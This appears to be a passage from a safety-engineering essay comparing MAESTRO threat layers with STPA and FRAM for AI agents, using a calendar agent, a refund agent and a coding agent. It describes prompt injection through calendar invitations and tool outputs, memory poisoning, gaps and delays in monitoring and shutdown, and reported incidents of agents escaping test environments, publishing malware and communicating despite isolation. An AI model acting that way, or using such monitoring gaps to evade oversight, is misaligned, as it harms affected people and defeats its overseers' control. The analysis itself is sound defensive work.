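| Calendar to agent | Events and results of updates | 2 | Goal manipulation; poisoned stored data; cascading false information |
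| Agent to email system | `send_email` commands | 1 and 3 | Tool misuse |
| Email system to agent | Confirmations and errors | 7 | None |

Some of these tags are debatable. For example, the calendar is also an outside application, so another analyst could reasonably put it in layer 7. That would change which team receives the work, but not the arrows or the unsafe control actions.

The email that reveals the private appointment shows what the tags add. The command comes from the agent, so the analyst begins with layers 1 and 3. The model may mention the appointment as a reason, to make the email more polite. A better model might do this less often, but the company can't assume it never will. The framework may also have given the model more information than it needed. To reschedule Bob's meeting, the agent only needs to know that the user is busy from noon to 1 p.m., so the developers could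 hide the appointment's title.

The feedback arrow comes from the calendar, which is in layer 2. A stranger's invitation may contain an instruction to list the user's other appointments in the next email. The people who manage the calendar could label text from outside senders as untrusted, and the developers could stop the agent from following any instructions in it.

The remaining arrow leads to the user, in layer 7. In the published example, the user only sees a question about moving the meeting to 3 p.m., and can sensibly answer "yes" without knowing what the email contains. The interface designer could show the user the draft whenever the software can't confirm that it is safe to send. Showing every draft would be simpler, but would bring back the problem of the overwhelmed approver.

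The analyst now has one rule that must hold whatever the cause, which is to keep private data out of emails to people who shouldn't see it. The analyst also has separate repairs for the people responsible for the model, the framework, the calendar and the user interface. An experienced STPA analyst might well have found the same causes without any tags, so the main benefit of the layers here is that each repair has an owner.

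The tags help less with the missing notice. The model might fail to request the email, the framework might stop the run too soon, or the email system might be down. The first two causes start inside the agent and have the same pair of tags as everything else the agent does. To assign the repair, someone still has to read the logs and find out whether the model requested the email.

### What has no match

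Untraceable actions are the only one of the six threats without an arrow. OWASP defines them as actions that nobody can trace or account for because of poor logging or opaque decisions. They have no arrow because the drawing contains no log and nobody who reads one. To fix this, the framework could record every tool call, and an administrator could review the record and suspend the agent if necessary. This would add a feedback arrow to the administrator and a command arrow back to the agent.

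Two of the arrows match none of the six threats. One runs from the user to the calendar, and the published privacy leak begins there. The user adds an appointment with a revealing title. This is normal for a private calendar, but it becomes dangerous when the calendar is connected to an agent that writes emails. A user who doesn't know about the connection has no reason to choose a vaguer title. The company could tell users what the agent can read, or let them mark an event as private when they add it.

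The other runs from the email system to the agent. Suppose the email system accepts a notice to Bob, but his mailbox is full and the message bounces an hour later. By then the agent has recorded the notice as sent, and it has no tool for reading the bounce message. The agent has followed SPEC2 exactly, but Bob still has the wrong time. A delivery report would help, although it wouldn't show whether Bob had read the email.

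This exercise used only six of OWASP's 17 threats, so a longer one would fill some of these gaps. For example, supply chain compromise would cover a malicious email tool that reports success without sending anything, though not a full mailbox.

Layers 4, 5 and 6 also have no arrows. The published description doesn't mention the machines that run the agent, any monitoring, or existing security controls, and a control structure can easily leave them out. Going through the layers is a useful reminder to add them, for example a log in layer 5 and the machine that runs the agent in layer 4. That machine deserves attention because an attacker who controlled it could change every command the agent sends.

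### Adding the checking software

The software that enforces the specifications belongs to layer 6. It is also a controller, because it allows or blocks each tool call. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers with safety analysis, and likewise counts the software that checks the model's work as a controller, along with the language model and the engineer on call. The analysis produces 29 principles for the tool, each enforced at a specific place in the code.

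If the calendar agent's checking software is treated as a controller, its own unsafe control actions need to be identified too. For example, it could block a notice after the agent has already moved the meeting. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious company could ban `send_email` after any `list_events` call to keep private details out of emails. But the agent has to list the events to find a conflict, and SPEC2 requires it to send notices after the update. In a run like the one with Bob's meeting, the agent could move the meeting under these rules but then couldn't notify Bob.

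The company could avoid this by having the software approve the email before it allows the update. If the email breaks SPEC1, the meeting stays where it is and the agent has to rewrite the email. This order prevents both hazards, although the user may have to wait a little longer.

The software could also fail when the model updates the meeting and ends its run without sending a notice. It can refuse a bad email by intercepting the tool call, but here there is no call to intercept. To enforce SPEC2, the software also has to check for missing notices at the end of every run. The developers could instead replace `update_event` with a tool that changes the meeting and notifies everyone in one operation, since there is little reason to let the model choose whether to send a routine notice.

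The most serious weakness is where the software gets its privacy labels. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to supply labels with its data, such as "public" or "private" for an event's title. The calendar would then supply both the text that the agent reads and the labels that the software uses to check the agent's emails. This creates the kind of combined failure that *HVA_CPS proposal* describes for industrial systems. A compromised calendar tool could label the appointment "public" and instruct the agent to copy it into an email. The agent would write the harmful email, and the software would approve it.

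Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but they want more safeguards for tools from an open market, such as approved vendors or certified labels. A simpler precaution for the calendar agent is to keep the details of every event private from anyone who isn't an attendee, which is already the default in SPEC1, and to ignore any looser label unless the user confirms it. But the attendee list also comes from the calendar, so an attacker who could add a name to the appointment would make that person appear entitled to see the details.

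## Which frame shows feedback paths?

Several of the calendar agent's failures began in feedback paths. A bounced email never reached the agent, the user never saw the draft that revealed the appointment, and the checking software accepted whatever labels the calendar supplied. An analyst has to know that a feedback path exists before judging whether it works.

Control structures have an advantage in showing feedback, because it is one of their two main kinds of arrow. Critics of layers could also argue that sorting a system into layers hides its loops. A software company's coding agent is a good test case because it runs tools and reads the results, it keeps notes between sessions, and a monitoring system reports on it to people who can stop it.

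### Three loops in a coding agent

| Loop | In a layer table | In a control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output returns to the model | The tool, the data and the model, each with its own threats | A command arrow to the tool and a feedback arrow back |
| The agent saves a note and reads it in a later session | Stored data in layer 2, with tampering as a threat | Often nothing, unless the analyst draws the memory as a separate box |
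| Monitoring reports reach a person who can intervene | The monitoring system in layer 5, with the threats to it | A feedback arrow to the person and a command arrow back to the agent |

Suppose an agent edits a program, runs its tests and uses the test output to decide what to change next. By mistake, the test software returns the results for yesterday's version. The agent concludes that the program works and stops, leaving a fault in it.

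*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) provides a good example of a layer table. Its entry for malicious content in messages between agents lists the weakness (too little checking), the attacker's method, a risk rating of "High" and three defences, one of which is tracking where data came from. The people who look after the data could act on all of this. Huang and Habler also warn that poisoned data can spread quickly from agent to agent, but the entry has no field for which decision a message will affect or where the result of that decision goes next.

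A control structure shows feedback paths. For the coding agent, the analyst would draw an arrow from the test software back to the agent and consider what the agent would believe if the test results were out of date.

Agents also read things that aren't feedback. If an agent looks up an error message on a website, the page doesn't reflect anything the agent has done. An analyst who draws only commands and feedback could leave out the website, along with any instructions an attacker has hidden there. Someone working through MAESTRO's data layer would be more likely to include the website.

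**Memory.** Suppose a developer tells the agent to skip a project's slow security tests for one afternoon. The agent saves this as a general note, and a month later another session follows it. Huang's list for layer 2 has no entry called memory poisoning. The closest entries are data tampering and compromised retrieval pipelines. The open-source MAESTRO playbook does include memory poisoning in its *Threat Taxonomy*, which describes malicious changes to an agent's memory or training data that corrupt its decisions, and lists shared memory as one sign that a system is exposed.

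That description covers only the half of the loop from the altered memory to the bad decision. It omits the agent's earlier decision, which altered the memory. The note about the tests also isn't malicious, so an analyst who read the entry literally would overlook it.

By default, a control structure shows the memory loop no better than a layered architecture does. STPA treats a controller's beliefs as part of the controller, so the diagram can leave the memory inside the box labelled "agent". To show the loop, the analyst must draw the memory separately, with one arrow for saving notes and another for recalling them. The arrows would still look the same whether a note came back after a second or after six weeks. Chu needed a separate time axis to capture that difference. The simplest fix is to write the delay next to the arrow.

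Huang's list for layer 5 includes false monitoring data, which can hide an incident from the security team. The list mentions the team only as people who don't know about the incident, and it doesn't cover what they would do if they found out.

The same gap appears in Huang and Habler's entry on log tampering. They recommend secure logging, checks that nobody has altered the logs, and software that detects unusual behaviour. A company could do all of this well and still have nobody reading the alerts.

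An analyst drawing a control structure has to decide who receives the alerts and what that person can do about them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because of deliberate tests. Members of two named teams received these for review, which answers the first question. But the checks happen after the agent has acted, so even a complete diagram could make the oversight look more effective than it is.

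### Do layers hide loops?

MAESTRO's examples partly support the critics. In Huang's example, an attack through a container moves from the infrastructure to the data to the model and stops there. In a real system, the corrupted model might then save more false data, which would also affect the next update. Huang and Habler's two cross-layer examples also run one way. In one, an attacker steals an agent's credentials in layer 6 and uses them to send malicious messages in layer 3.

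An analyst using layers can still add the return arrow. Huang's first step is to identify each agent's interactions, and the third is to examine how a weakness in one layer could affect others. People who use MAESTRO have also described loops. In the playbook's example, an invented expense rule came back to the model as company policy. It is therefore too strong to say that the layers hide feedback paths, but the analyst has to remember that effects might come back.

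Checking the layers in pairs can miss feedback paths. Seven layers give 42 directions in which one layer could affect another (7 × 6). An analyst could check all 42 and still miss the expense loop, because it passes through three layers and each link looks like an ordinary one-way dependency.

The code scanner TITO is a stronger argument for layered architectures. In a Cloud Security Alliance article, Steven Leath and Ken Huang describe TITO's scan of a sample assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats.

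A scanner built around MAESTRO traced one threat from a user's message, which went into the model's prompt without any checks. It followed the model's reply to the code that launches tools, which had no permission system, and from there to the tools themselves. It also found the memory loop. The assistant saved its conversations in long-term memory, so a single malicious message could influence all its later conversations.

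The scanner found the route by following data flows through the code. The layers labeled each step and added some context, but they were probably not the main reason it found the route. Leath and Huang write the attack as a chain from layer 1 to layer 3 to layer 4, and mention the return through memory separately. Their example is good evidence for combining layers with a map of data flows, but weaker evidence for using a layer table on its own. It also comes from a single sample system that the scanner's developers chose.

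A map of data flows can show that an alert travels from the monitoring system to an administrator's screen, but not whether the administrator has the authority to stop the agent. TITO can't yet trace the alert's path, because it analyses code and covers only layers 1 to 3. Leath and Huang plan to add data from running systems so that it also covers monitoring and the other upper layers.

### A company's coding agent under three methods

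The most detailed evidence on feedback around a coding agent comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an imaginary AI company that uses its own coding agent, and based it on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about themselves. The company already has automated monitoring, human code review, restrictions on where the agent can run, and an incident-handling process.

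Their concern is that people could lose the ability to limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Timing matters because a person might have every power needed to stop the agent but learn of the problem too late.

They considered several older methods, such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failure of particular parts. They rejected these because control might slip away gradually with no clear failure to trace. They chose STPA and two other methods:

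- **STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) takes a description of how an organisation should work and looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.
- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) examines whether ordinary variation in people's and machines' work could add up to harm, even if every safeguard works as designed.

#### Policies with no named owner

AI companies don't publish the kind of description that STECA needs, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They turned it into a table with 21 rows, each listing a controller, an action, the process the action affects, and the feedback channel through which the controller learns what happened. Where they found no information in the public sources, they wrote "absent" instead of guessing.

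Four rows have no named controller and five have no feedback channel; three have neither. The documents don't identify who keeps the agent's access policy up to date, who assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, who can pause or restrict the model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to learn who is responsible for them.

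The sources describe enforcement in much more detail, including access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without approval, automated tests of security-related code, and restricted environments. They don't identify who writes the rules these controls enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice what many small changes add up to. If a company granted the agent one reasonable exception a week, the agent would have 52 after a year, and perhaps nobody would be responsible for reviewing them together.

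Decisions about deployment are similarly unbalanced. A named safety officer can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody in the sources has the power to withdraw it.

Carlucci and colleagues note that these are gaps in the public record, and that the companies may well have people in these roles without naming them. For each gap, they looked for outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts. Where that evidence wasn't enough to settle the question, they recommend that companies disclose the answer.

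These results come from a table, so a drawing isn't essential for showing feedback paths, as long as the table has a column for them. A company that already uses MAESTRO could add two columns to its threat table, one for who can act on a problem and one for how that person would find out. Empty cells would then show much the same gaps in layer 5.

#### The shutdown command that comes too late

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure with three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the company's use of AI and can shut down an agent. A software engineer gives the agent its tasks and can change its permissions or shut it down. The agent is the third controller, because it writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase.

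One unsafe control action they single out is the safety team shutting down the agent after it has produced harmful output. The team gives the right command to the right agent, but too late.

Their full list links this late command to four general causes:

| Cause | A possible repair |
|---|---|
| The decision has to go through a slow procedure | Let the person on duty stop the agent without further approval |
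| The warning is lost or waits in a queue | Deliver urgent warnings directly |
| Routine data buries the warning | Send fewer, more relevant alerts |
| Automated systems have already used the harmful output | Hold the agent's changes until someone has checked them |

The repairs in the table are examples, but they show why separating the causes is useful. If the safety team needs three signatures to shut down an agent, a faster monitoring system will save very little time.

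Public sources suggest a delay of around 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review, but some agents work for hours or even a full day. If monitoring only starts when an eight-hour session ends, a person might learn about the agent's first action eight and a half hours after it happened. Some companies use software that blocks the riskiest actions immediately, so the delay wouldn't apply to everything the agent does.

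An ordinary feedback arrow wouldn't show this problem. Carlucci and colleagues address it by requiring oversight to work faster than the agent whenever an action affects safety. If it can't, the company has to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up.

Their records could connect all of this better. They list a separate hazard for an agent that works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene, but their table links the late shutdown to other hazards, such as excessive permissions and safeguards that don't match the model's abilities. Someone who looked up the speed hazard would miss its clearest example.

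The list of causes also deserves some caution. A language model produced about 250 detailed scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues checked, and a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general ones. The researchers call these candidates and say the list may be incomplete.

#### The loop that STPA did not trace

FRAM starts with activities instead of controllers. Carlucci and colleagues used six: the developer's work with the agent, the agent's own coding, the review and merging of changes, monitoring, and, in the background, providing computers and setting policies. They connected two activities wherever the output of one affects the other, for instance as an input, a resource or a rule.

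Some of the connections form a loop. The agent writes code and explains it, the developer submits the change, and reviewers add it to the codebase, which the agent reads when it starts the next task. Over several months, the agent writes more and more of the tests, documentation and existing code that people use to judge whether its new code is normal.

If the agent tends to forget to check whether a user's login has expired, it will probably forget to write tests for this too. A reviewer might notice the missing check at first, but after hundreds of similar changes, code without it looks like the company's usual style. This can happen even if no reviewer is careless and the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

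A control structure ought to reveal this kind of feedback path, but this one came from FRAM. The STPA analysis did include a hazard in which an AI system influences the standards that people use to evaluate it. The FRAM analysis showed one way everyday work could lead to that hazard.

A likely reason is that STPA examines commands one at a time. In the STPA table, the only unsafe control action linked to this hazard is the agent writing code with security flaws or other harmful content. In the loop, every change could be acceptable when someone reviews it, so no command stands out as unsafe. The drawing showed the codebase as the thing the agent controls, but not as the standard for judging the agent.

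A more detailed control structure might have included that role, perhaps with a separate box for the tests, but Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple. They also ran the three methods in parallel and used a language model to suggest possible patterns for FRAM. Their study is good evidence that an analyst can draw a control structure and overlook an important loop, but weaker evidence that STPA couldn't have found it, since other analysts might have drawn the system differently.

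FRAM produced three more patterns, all of which affect how well feedback works:

- **Safeguards weaken together.** The same policies affect the agent, the developers, the reviewers and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, a company may allow more exceptions and drop warnings that rarely find anything, so that several safeguards get weaker at once.
- **A new model arrives overnight.** The company replaces the agent's model, but the monitoring still has settings for the old one.
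- **Reviewers read the agent's explanation first.** They then tend to check whether the code matches the explanation, when they should be judging the code independently.

The monitoring report may also arrive after the reviewers have accepted the code. FRAM's diagram connects monitoring to review, but the reviewers often have to decide without the report.

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM outside its usual conditions. FRAM is for studying how people actually work, but they had only public documents about how people are supposed to work. FRAM users normally assume that technology behaves steadily, which Carlucci and colleagues had to give up for an AI agent. FRAM users also assume that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. However, it is reassuring that the team rejected two other patterns the method suggested, one because the company's existing controls made it unrealistic.

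The study compared STPA with testing models on their own, not with MAESTRO. The MAESTRO entry closest to the codebase loop is in layer 5, where an adversary manipulates the tests used to evaluate an agent. An analyst who ignored the word "adversary" could have used that entry to identify the case where an agent gradually writes its own tests.

On the evidence so far, a control structure is the better frame for tool output and monitoring because it represents both the returning information and the person who needs it. Neither frame reliably shows feedback loops through memory and other shared material that changes slowly, unless the analyst deliberately looks for them. FRAM seems worth adding for an agent that works for months on the same codebase or set of documents.

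Even a complete drawing won't show whether the feedback is still good enough. Carlucci and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers, how much time passes between an alert and an intervention, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. They would give the full figures to an auditor and publish only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

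### Paths that appear after the drawing

A diagram that shows every path correctly can be outdated a week later, because an agent's tools can change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a page of official documentation for the standard that connects agents to tools, new tools can appear on a server while an agent is running. The software that connects the agent has to subscribe to be notified of changes. In the version released in July, that software can select which types of change to be notified about (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company that doesn't subscribe to changes in the tool list is missing a feedback path, and may find out about a new tool only when it next requests the list.

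Agents can appear in the same way. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent finds another by reading its Agent Card, a public file that lists the second agent's abilities and how to contact it. The first agent can add or drop partners after launch. When it hands over a task, it can wait for the finished result or ask for updates. Some tasks take days or weeks, and this choice determines whether the first agent can notice a problem before the work is done.

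#### What stays the same in a layer table

MAESTRO's layers stay the same when new agents appear. A newly discovered agent belongs in layer 7, and the server it runs on belongs in layer 4. Habler and colleagues could assign a forged Agent Card to layers 3 and 4 without knowing which agents will read it. A company can therefore use the same checklist for every new agent, even if nobody there can draw a control structure.

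Huang's list for layer 7 also includes threats to how agents are found. An attacker might add a malicious agent to a registry, or manipulate search results so that other agents choose it. A control structure that shows only the agents already in use would probably omit the registry.

The disadvantage is that a layer table for an agent with twelve tools can look much like one for an agent with two. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes attacks that combine harmless tools. In one example, a weather service returns text containing a malicious instruction and a file tool then writes that text to disk, with both tools working as intended.

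If the output of any tool can affect the use of any other, *n* tools have *n*(*n* − 1) routes between them, so going from five tools to six raises the number of routes from 20 to 30. An analyst could not see this increase from the names of the layers.

#### What has to change in a control structure

A control structure does have to change, but often by less than you would expect from those numbers. All tool results pass through the agent, so the analyst can add a new tool with one box and two arrows. The losses and hazards usually stay the same. Reviewing the existing commands is harder. Writing to a file may be safe while the agent reads only the company's own documents, but dangerous once it also reads text from an outside weather service.

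Shen and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require companies to fix the version of a tool's description or sign it, so a server that passes a security check today may behave differently tomorrow. The boxes, arrows and layer labels in a diagram of the system would all still be correct, even though the tool had changed.

Feedback paths can also disappear. The July version of MCP marks its logging feature as out of date. The feature will keep working for at least a year, but developers shouldn't use it in new systems. A company that relies on it to monitor tools will eventually need another way to monitor them.

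Automatic checks can help with some of these changes. When a developer proposes a code change, TITO can report only the threats that the change would add. Leath and Huang argue that this is far more useful than repeating the full list, because people stop reading warnings they have already seen. But a new tool on somebody else's server doesn't change the company's code, so this check would miss it. Leath and Huang list the detection of changed tool registrations among their plans for the scanner.

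Another option is to treat adding a tool as a control action. The analyst draws who can add tools to the agent and how that person learns which tools are connected. A company could let tools that only read public information join automatically, and keep any tool that sends messages, deletes files or spends money switched off until someone has updated the drawing. This would slow developers down a little, but it would limit the redrawing to the tools most likely to cause harm.

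That rule works only for known connections. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had communicated with one another. An analyst who relied on design documents would miss such a connection in either frame, so it is worth regularly comparing the drawing with records of what the agents do.

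## Which frame shows unsafe actions, and what does it miss?

An accurate drawing of an agent's connections doesn't show which commands could do harm. In STPA, the analyst checks whether each command could do harm if it is given, withheld, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, this step comes before looking for causes or checking which safeguards exist. A threat catalogue starts with causes, so its entries may not cover all four cases.

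### The Top 10 by type of unsafe action

The sorting below is new and involves some judgement. It uses the December 2025 edition of the Top 10, which OWASP still lists as its latest. The middle column is based on published examples of each entry and on OWASP's definitions, which Chris Hughes (2025), a member of the list's review board, quotes in the newsletter *Resilient Cyber*. The last column gives another way the same threat could lead to an unsafe command.

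| Entry | Types in the definition or examples | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Given | Withheld: the agent drops the user's task to follow the attacker's |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Given; wrong duration (calling a costly service far too often) | Mistimed: the agent deletes old records before it has copied them |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Given; wrong duration (keeping access after a task ends) | Withheld: someone with the agent's credentials turns off a scheduled payment |
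| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Given | Withheld: a compromised tool hides a warning, so the agent doesn't respond |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Given | Withheld: the code crashes the agent halfway through its task |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Given | Withheld: a false note marks an unpaid refund as paid |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Given; mistimed (an attacker replays an old message) | Withheld: a forged "already done" message stops an agent from acting |
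| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Given | Withheld: several agents wait for one that has stopped |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Given; mistimed (a decision takes effect before a final check) | Withheld: a reassured person doesn't step in |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Given; wrong duration (harmful behaviour outlasts its cause) | Withheld: the agent skips part of a job and reports it as finished |

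All ten entries cover giving a harmful command. Three also cover the wrong duration, and two cover bad timing. None of the definitions describes failing to give a necessary command, although nine of the threats could easily cause that failure.

Some placements in the middle column are generous. Each extra call to a costly service is a separate command, so a stricter analyst would put all of these calls under "given". The "wrong duration" label for rogue agents relies on a security vendor's page, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, which describes an agent that keeps sending data out after someone removes the poisoned content that triggered the sending.

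Wrong durations are rare because most tool calls happen once and are over. When Carlucci and colleagues applied the four types to a coding agent, they left the duration column blank for shutting the agent down and for sending it instructions. There is no similar reason for withheld commands to be rare.

Chang and colleagues describe the narrow scope of OWASP's top ten as intentional, though they also count it as a weakness. The list's definition of goal hijacking includes attacks on an agent's choice of tasks, which could cover making the agent drop a task. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) places "decision-fatigue" attacks under ASI09, and a worn-out reviewer may stop opening requests as well as approve bad ones. An analyst who is already thinking about omissions can therefore fit them into the list, but others could overlook them because it mostly describes stolen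 data and deleted files.

### Harm from doing nothing

Suppose a company relies on an agent to renew its website's security certificate. The reminder goes to a mail folder the agent doesn't read, so the certificate expires and customers can't log in. Nobody has deceived the agent, its memory is accurate, and it hasn't misused a tool. The nearest entry is probably Rogue Agents, but this agent just failed to renew a certificate, and *The Agent Incident Registry* applies that code only when an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope.

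An STPA analyst would find this failure by asking what happens if the agent doesn't issue the renewal command. The analyst doesn't need to think of the mail folder first, since it comes up later as one possible cause.

Published STPA analyses contain many failures to act, like the calendar agent's missing notices. In the table by Carlucci and colleagues, a software engineer fails to shut down an agent that has stopped responding, or to correct one that isn't doing the task as specified, and an agent fails to write code after receiving a valid instruction. Besides the late shutdown, the table also includes shutting down an agent that is working normally, and shutting one down before it is clear that it has stopped responding. A company that considered only missed shutdowns might adopt the rule "if in doubt, shut it down", which would cause these last two failures.

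*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied the same four types to an AI tool for safety analysis. The results included an unlogged call to the language model, which is an omission, and a report emailed before its errors are resolved, which is bad timing.

Harm without an attacker is common enough in public records to deserve this attention. Of the registry's 487 records, 92 involved no adversary, and 87 of those involved real harm. The registry also covers autonomous machines that don't use generative AI, so the count for generative systems is more relevant to agents. Generative systems took the action in 336 records, and 81 of those involved real harm. In 34 of the 81, no adversary set off the event. The mechanisms documented across the registry include destructive shell commands and agents publishing things nobody asked them to.

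These figures aren't failure rates. People often hear about an accident because it hurt someone, while researchers publish many attacks before anyone has used them. The registry's creators also work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. But the records still show a problem with testing agents only against attacks. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a widely used test set, a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a database by mistake.

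The registry doesn't reliably show how often agents fail by doing nothing. An event qualifies only if it involves a system that acts, becomes a target, produces output that a person acts on, or undergoes a security test. The expired certificate doesn't clearly qualify, and few people would report it as an AI incident.

### What the layers show without an attacker

MAESTRO does better than the Top 10 here. At least five of the entries that Huang lists by layer need no attacker:

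- An agent's published description may overstate what it can do (layer 7).
- A biased security agent may leave some systems poorly protected (layer 6).
- A badly configured security agent may break privacy rules (layer 6).
- Nobody may be able to explain why a security agent made a decision (layer 6).
- Logs may expose private data because someone set them up wrongly (layer 5).

A goal misalignment cascade, one of the cross-layer threats, could also begin with an honest mistake, although Huang's example is poisoned data.

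Some of these entries can lead to omissions, where an agent fails to do something it should. The biased security agent withholds protection that a system needs. If a customer-service agent passes urgent complaints to another agent whose description wrongly says it is available around the clock, a complaint at 2 a.m. will wait until morning. Denial of service also stops agents from taking necessary actions.

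The layers leave out the command and its context. The entry for denial of service at the data layer would prompt the shop's database team to keep the order records available. It wouldn't show that the refund agent can cope with an hour's outage, while a two-week outage would make the shop break its promise to pay refunds within 14 days. An analyst can add this information, but MAESTRO has no step that requires it.

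*MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026) applies the framework to incidents in which agents did the damage without an outside attacker. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured container had left the connection open.

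In one of those runs, a fictional set-up document mentioned a software package that didn't exist. The model decided to create the package. It obtained an email address, passed a phone check, registered an account and published malware, which ran on fifteen real machines in about an hour.

Huang points out that a checklist for each layer would not have revealed this kind of threat. A review of the infrastructure would have found a misconfigured container, and a review of the tests would have found a false sentence in a prompt, but neither looks serious without the other. This is a concession from MAESTRO's creator, though his solution is to examine the connections between layers, which the method already includes.

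The analysis also shows that a list of affected layers may reveal little. Huang finds problems in all seven layers for both Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, yet he considers the causes very different. Anthropic's models used access that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models worked hard to find a way out of a sealed network.

One of Huang's main remedies is to halt the run, a command nobody gave in either case. He wants software to do this automatically if an agent connects to an address outside the test, reads stored credentials, signs up for an email account, publishes a package, or contacts more than 50 machines in five minutes. In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action is that the monitoring system doesn't halt a test after it has reached the real internet. Huang identified the missing command using the layers, so it is possible to find one that way. But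 he was working backwards from incidents, while an analyst considering withheld commands could have identified this unsafe control action before the first run.

### MAESTRO entries with no command in them

The comparison looks different in reverse. Seven of MAESTRO's 50 entries by layer involve no obvious control action. This selection is also new.

| Entry | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | 1 | An attacker asks the model many questions and uses the answers to make a copy |
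| Membership inference | 1 | An attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Data exfiltration | 2 | An attacker steals stored data |
| Model inversion or extraction | 2 | An attacker reconstructs the training data, or the model, from its answers |
| Resource hijacking | 4 | An attacker uses the agent's machines to mine cryptocurrency |
| Data leakage through observability | 5 | Logs or dashboards expose private data |
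| Extraction of a security agent's model | 6 | An attacker copies the model to learn how to get past it |

All of these except resource hijacking involve information reaching the wrong people, as does data leakage among the cross-layer threats. Monitoring tools that send data to an attacker and the repurposing of a model for malicious work are borderline cases, so another analyst might count eight or nine.

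The earlier STPA analysis of the refund agent would have missed all seven, because its two hazards were paying too much and paying too late. A competitor could copy the shop's model by sending it thousands of ordinary questions, and every refund would still be correct. Someone mining cryptocurrency on the shop's servers would cost the shop money, but neither hazard covers that loss.

Critics noticed this weakness well before language-model agents existed. Yu, Wagner and Luo summarise several objections to STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). Schmittner, Ma and Puschner reported in 2016 that STPA-Sec ignored data exchanges not directly connected to controlling a process and couldn't cover properties such as confidentiality.

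### Treating disclosure as a loss or a command

The simplest way to cover disclosure in STPA is to name it as a loss. The analysis of the calendar agent flagged the email about the private appointment because it included privacy as a value from the start.

The claim that STPA-Sec can't deal with confidentiality is too strong. Yu and colleagues, who wrote their paper to improve on STPA-Sec, analysed a digital car key with both the original method and their own. In both analyses, they named leaking sensitive information as something to prevent. Using STPA-Sec, they then found that the car's door controller might register with the server in a way that exposed data.

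Naming the loss gives the analyst a reason to look for leaks, but not a place to look. An analyst can find a place by treating the release of information as a control action, which makes all four types of unsafe action available:

- **Given:** the refund agent shows one customer's address to another.
- **Withheld:** it doesn't tell a customer that the shop has recalled a dangerous product.
- **Mistimed:** it announces a price cut a day early.
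- **Wrong duration:** it keeps answering an account that has already asked 100,000 questions.

The last of these describes model stealing quite well. Each answer is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks answers one at a time would miss the theft, but limiting the number of questions per account would make the theft slower and more expensive. It is also useful to consider withheld information, because a company that thinks only about confidentiality may build an agent that doesn't mention the recall.

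This approach works less well when nobody decides to release anything. A thief can copy a database without the agent issuing a command. An analyst could examine the administrator's earlier decision to grant access to the database, or to a dashboard full of private logs. STPA allows this, but the analyst first has to know that the database or dashboard matters. In membership inference, the attacker draws a conclusion from answers that may all be correct and properly authorised.

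Treating an answer as a control action also stretches the idea of control. A control action is supposed to change or constrain a process, and someone reading an answer isn't a process that the agent controls. This matters little in practice, as long as the analyst doesn't assume the agent can take the information back.

### Data flows and a digital car key

Yu and colleagues' method, STPA-DFSec, keeps STPA's four steps but replaces the control structure with a data flow diagram. Each box is a function, such as encrypting or sending data, and each arrow is data moving between functions. The analyst records each function's inputs, how it processes them, its outputs, and the computing environment it runs in.

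The analyst first lists losses and vulnerabilities, and labels each vulnerability as a problem of confidentiality, integrity (altered data or behaviour) or availability. A general list of losses includes sensitive information and reputation, which reminds the analyst to consider disclosure.

The third step replaces STPA's four types with three questions about whether harm could follow if the function doesn't run, runs under the wrong conditions, or runs at the wrong time. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, how other functions call it, its computing resources, and the links that carry its data.

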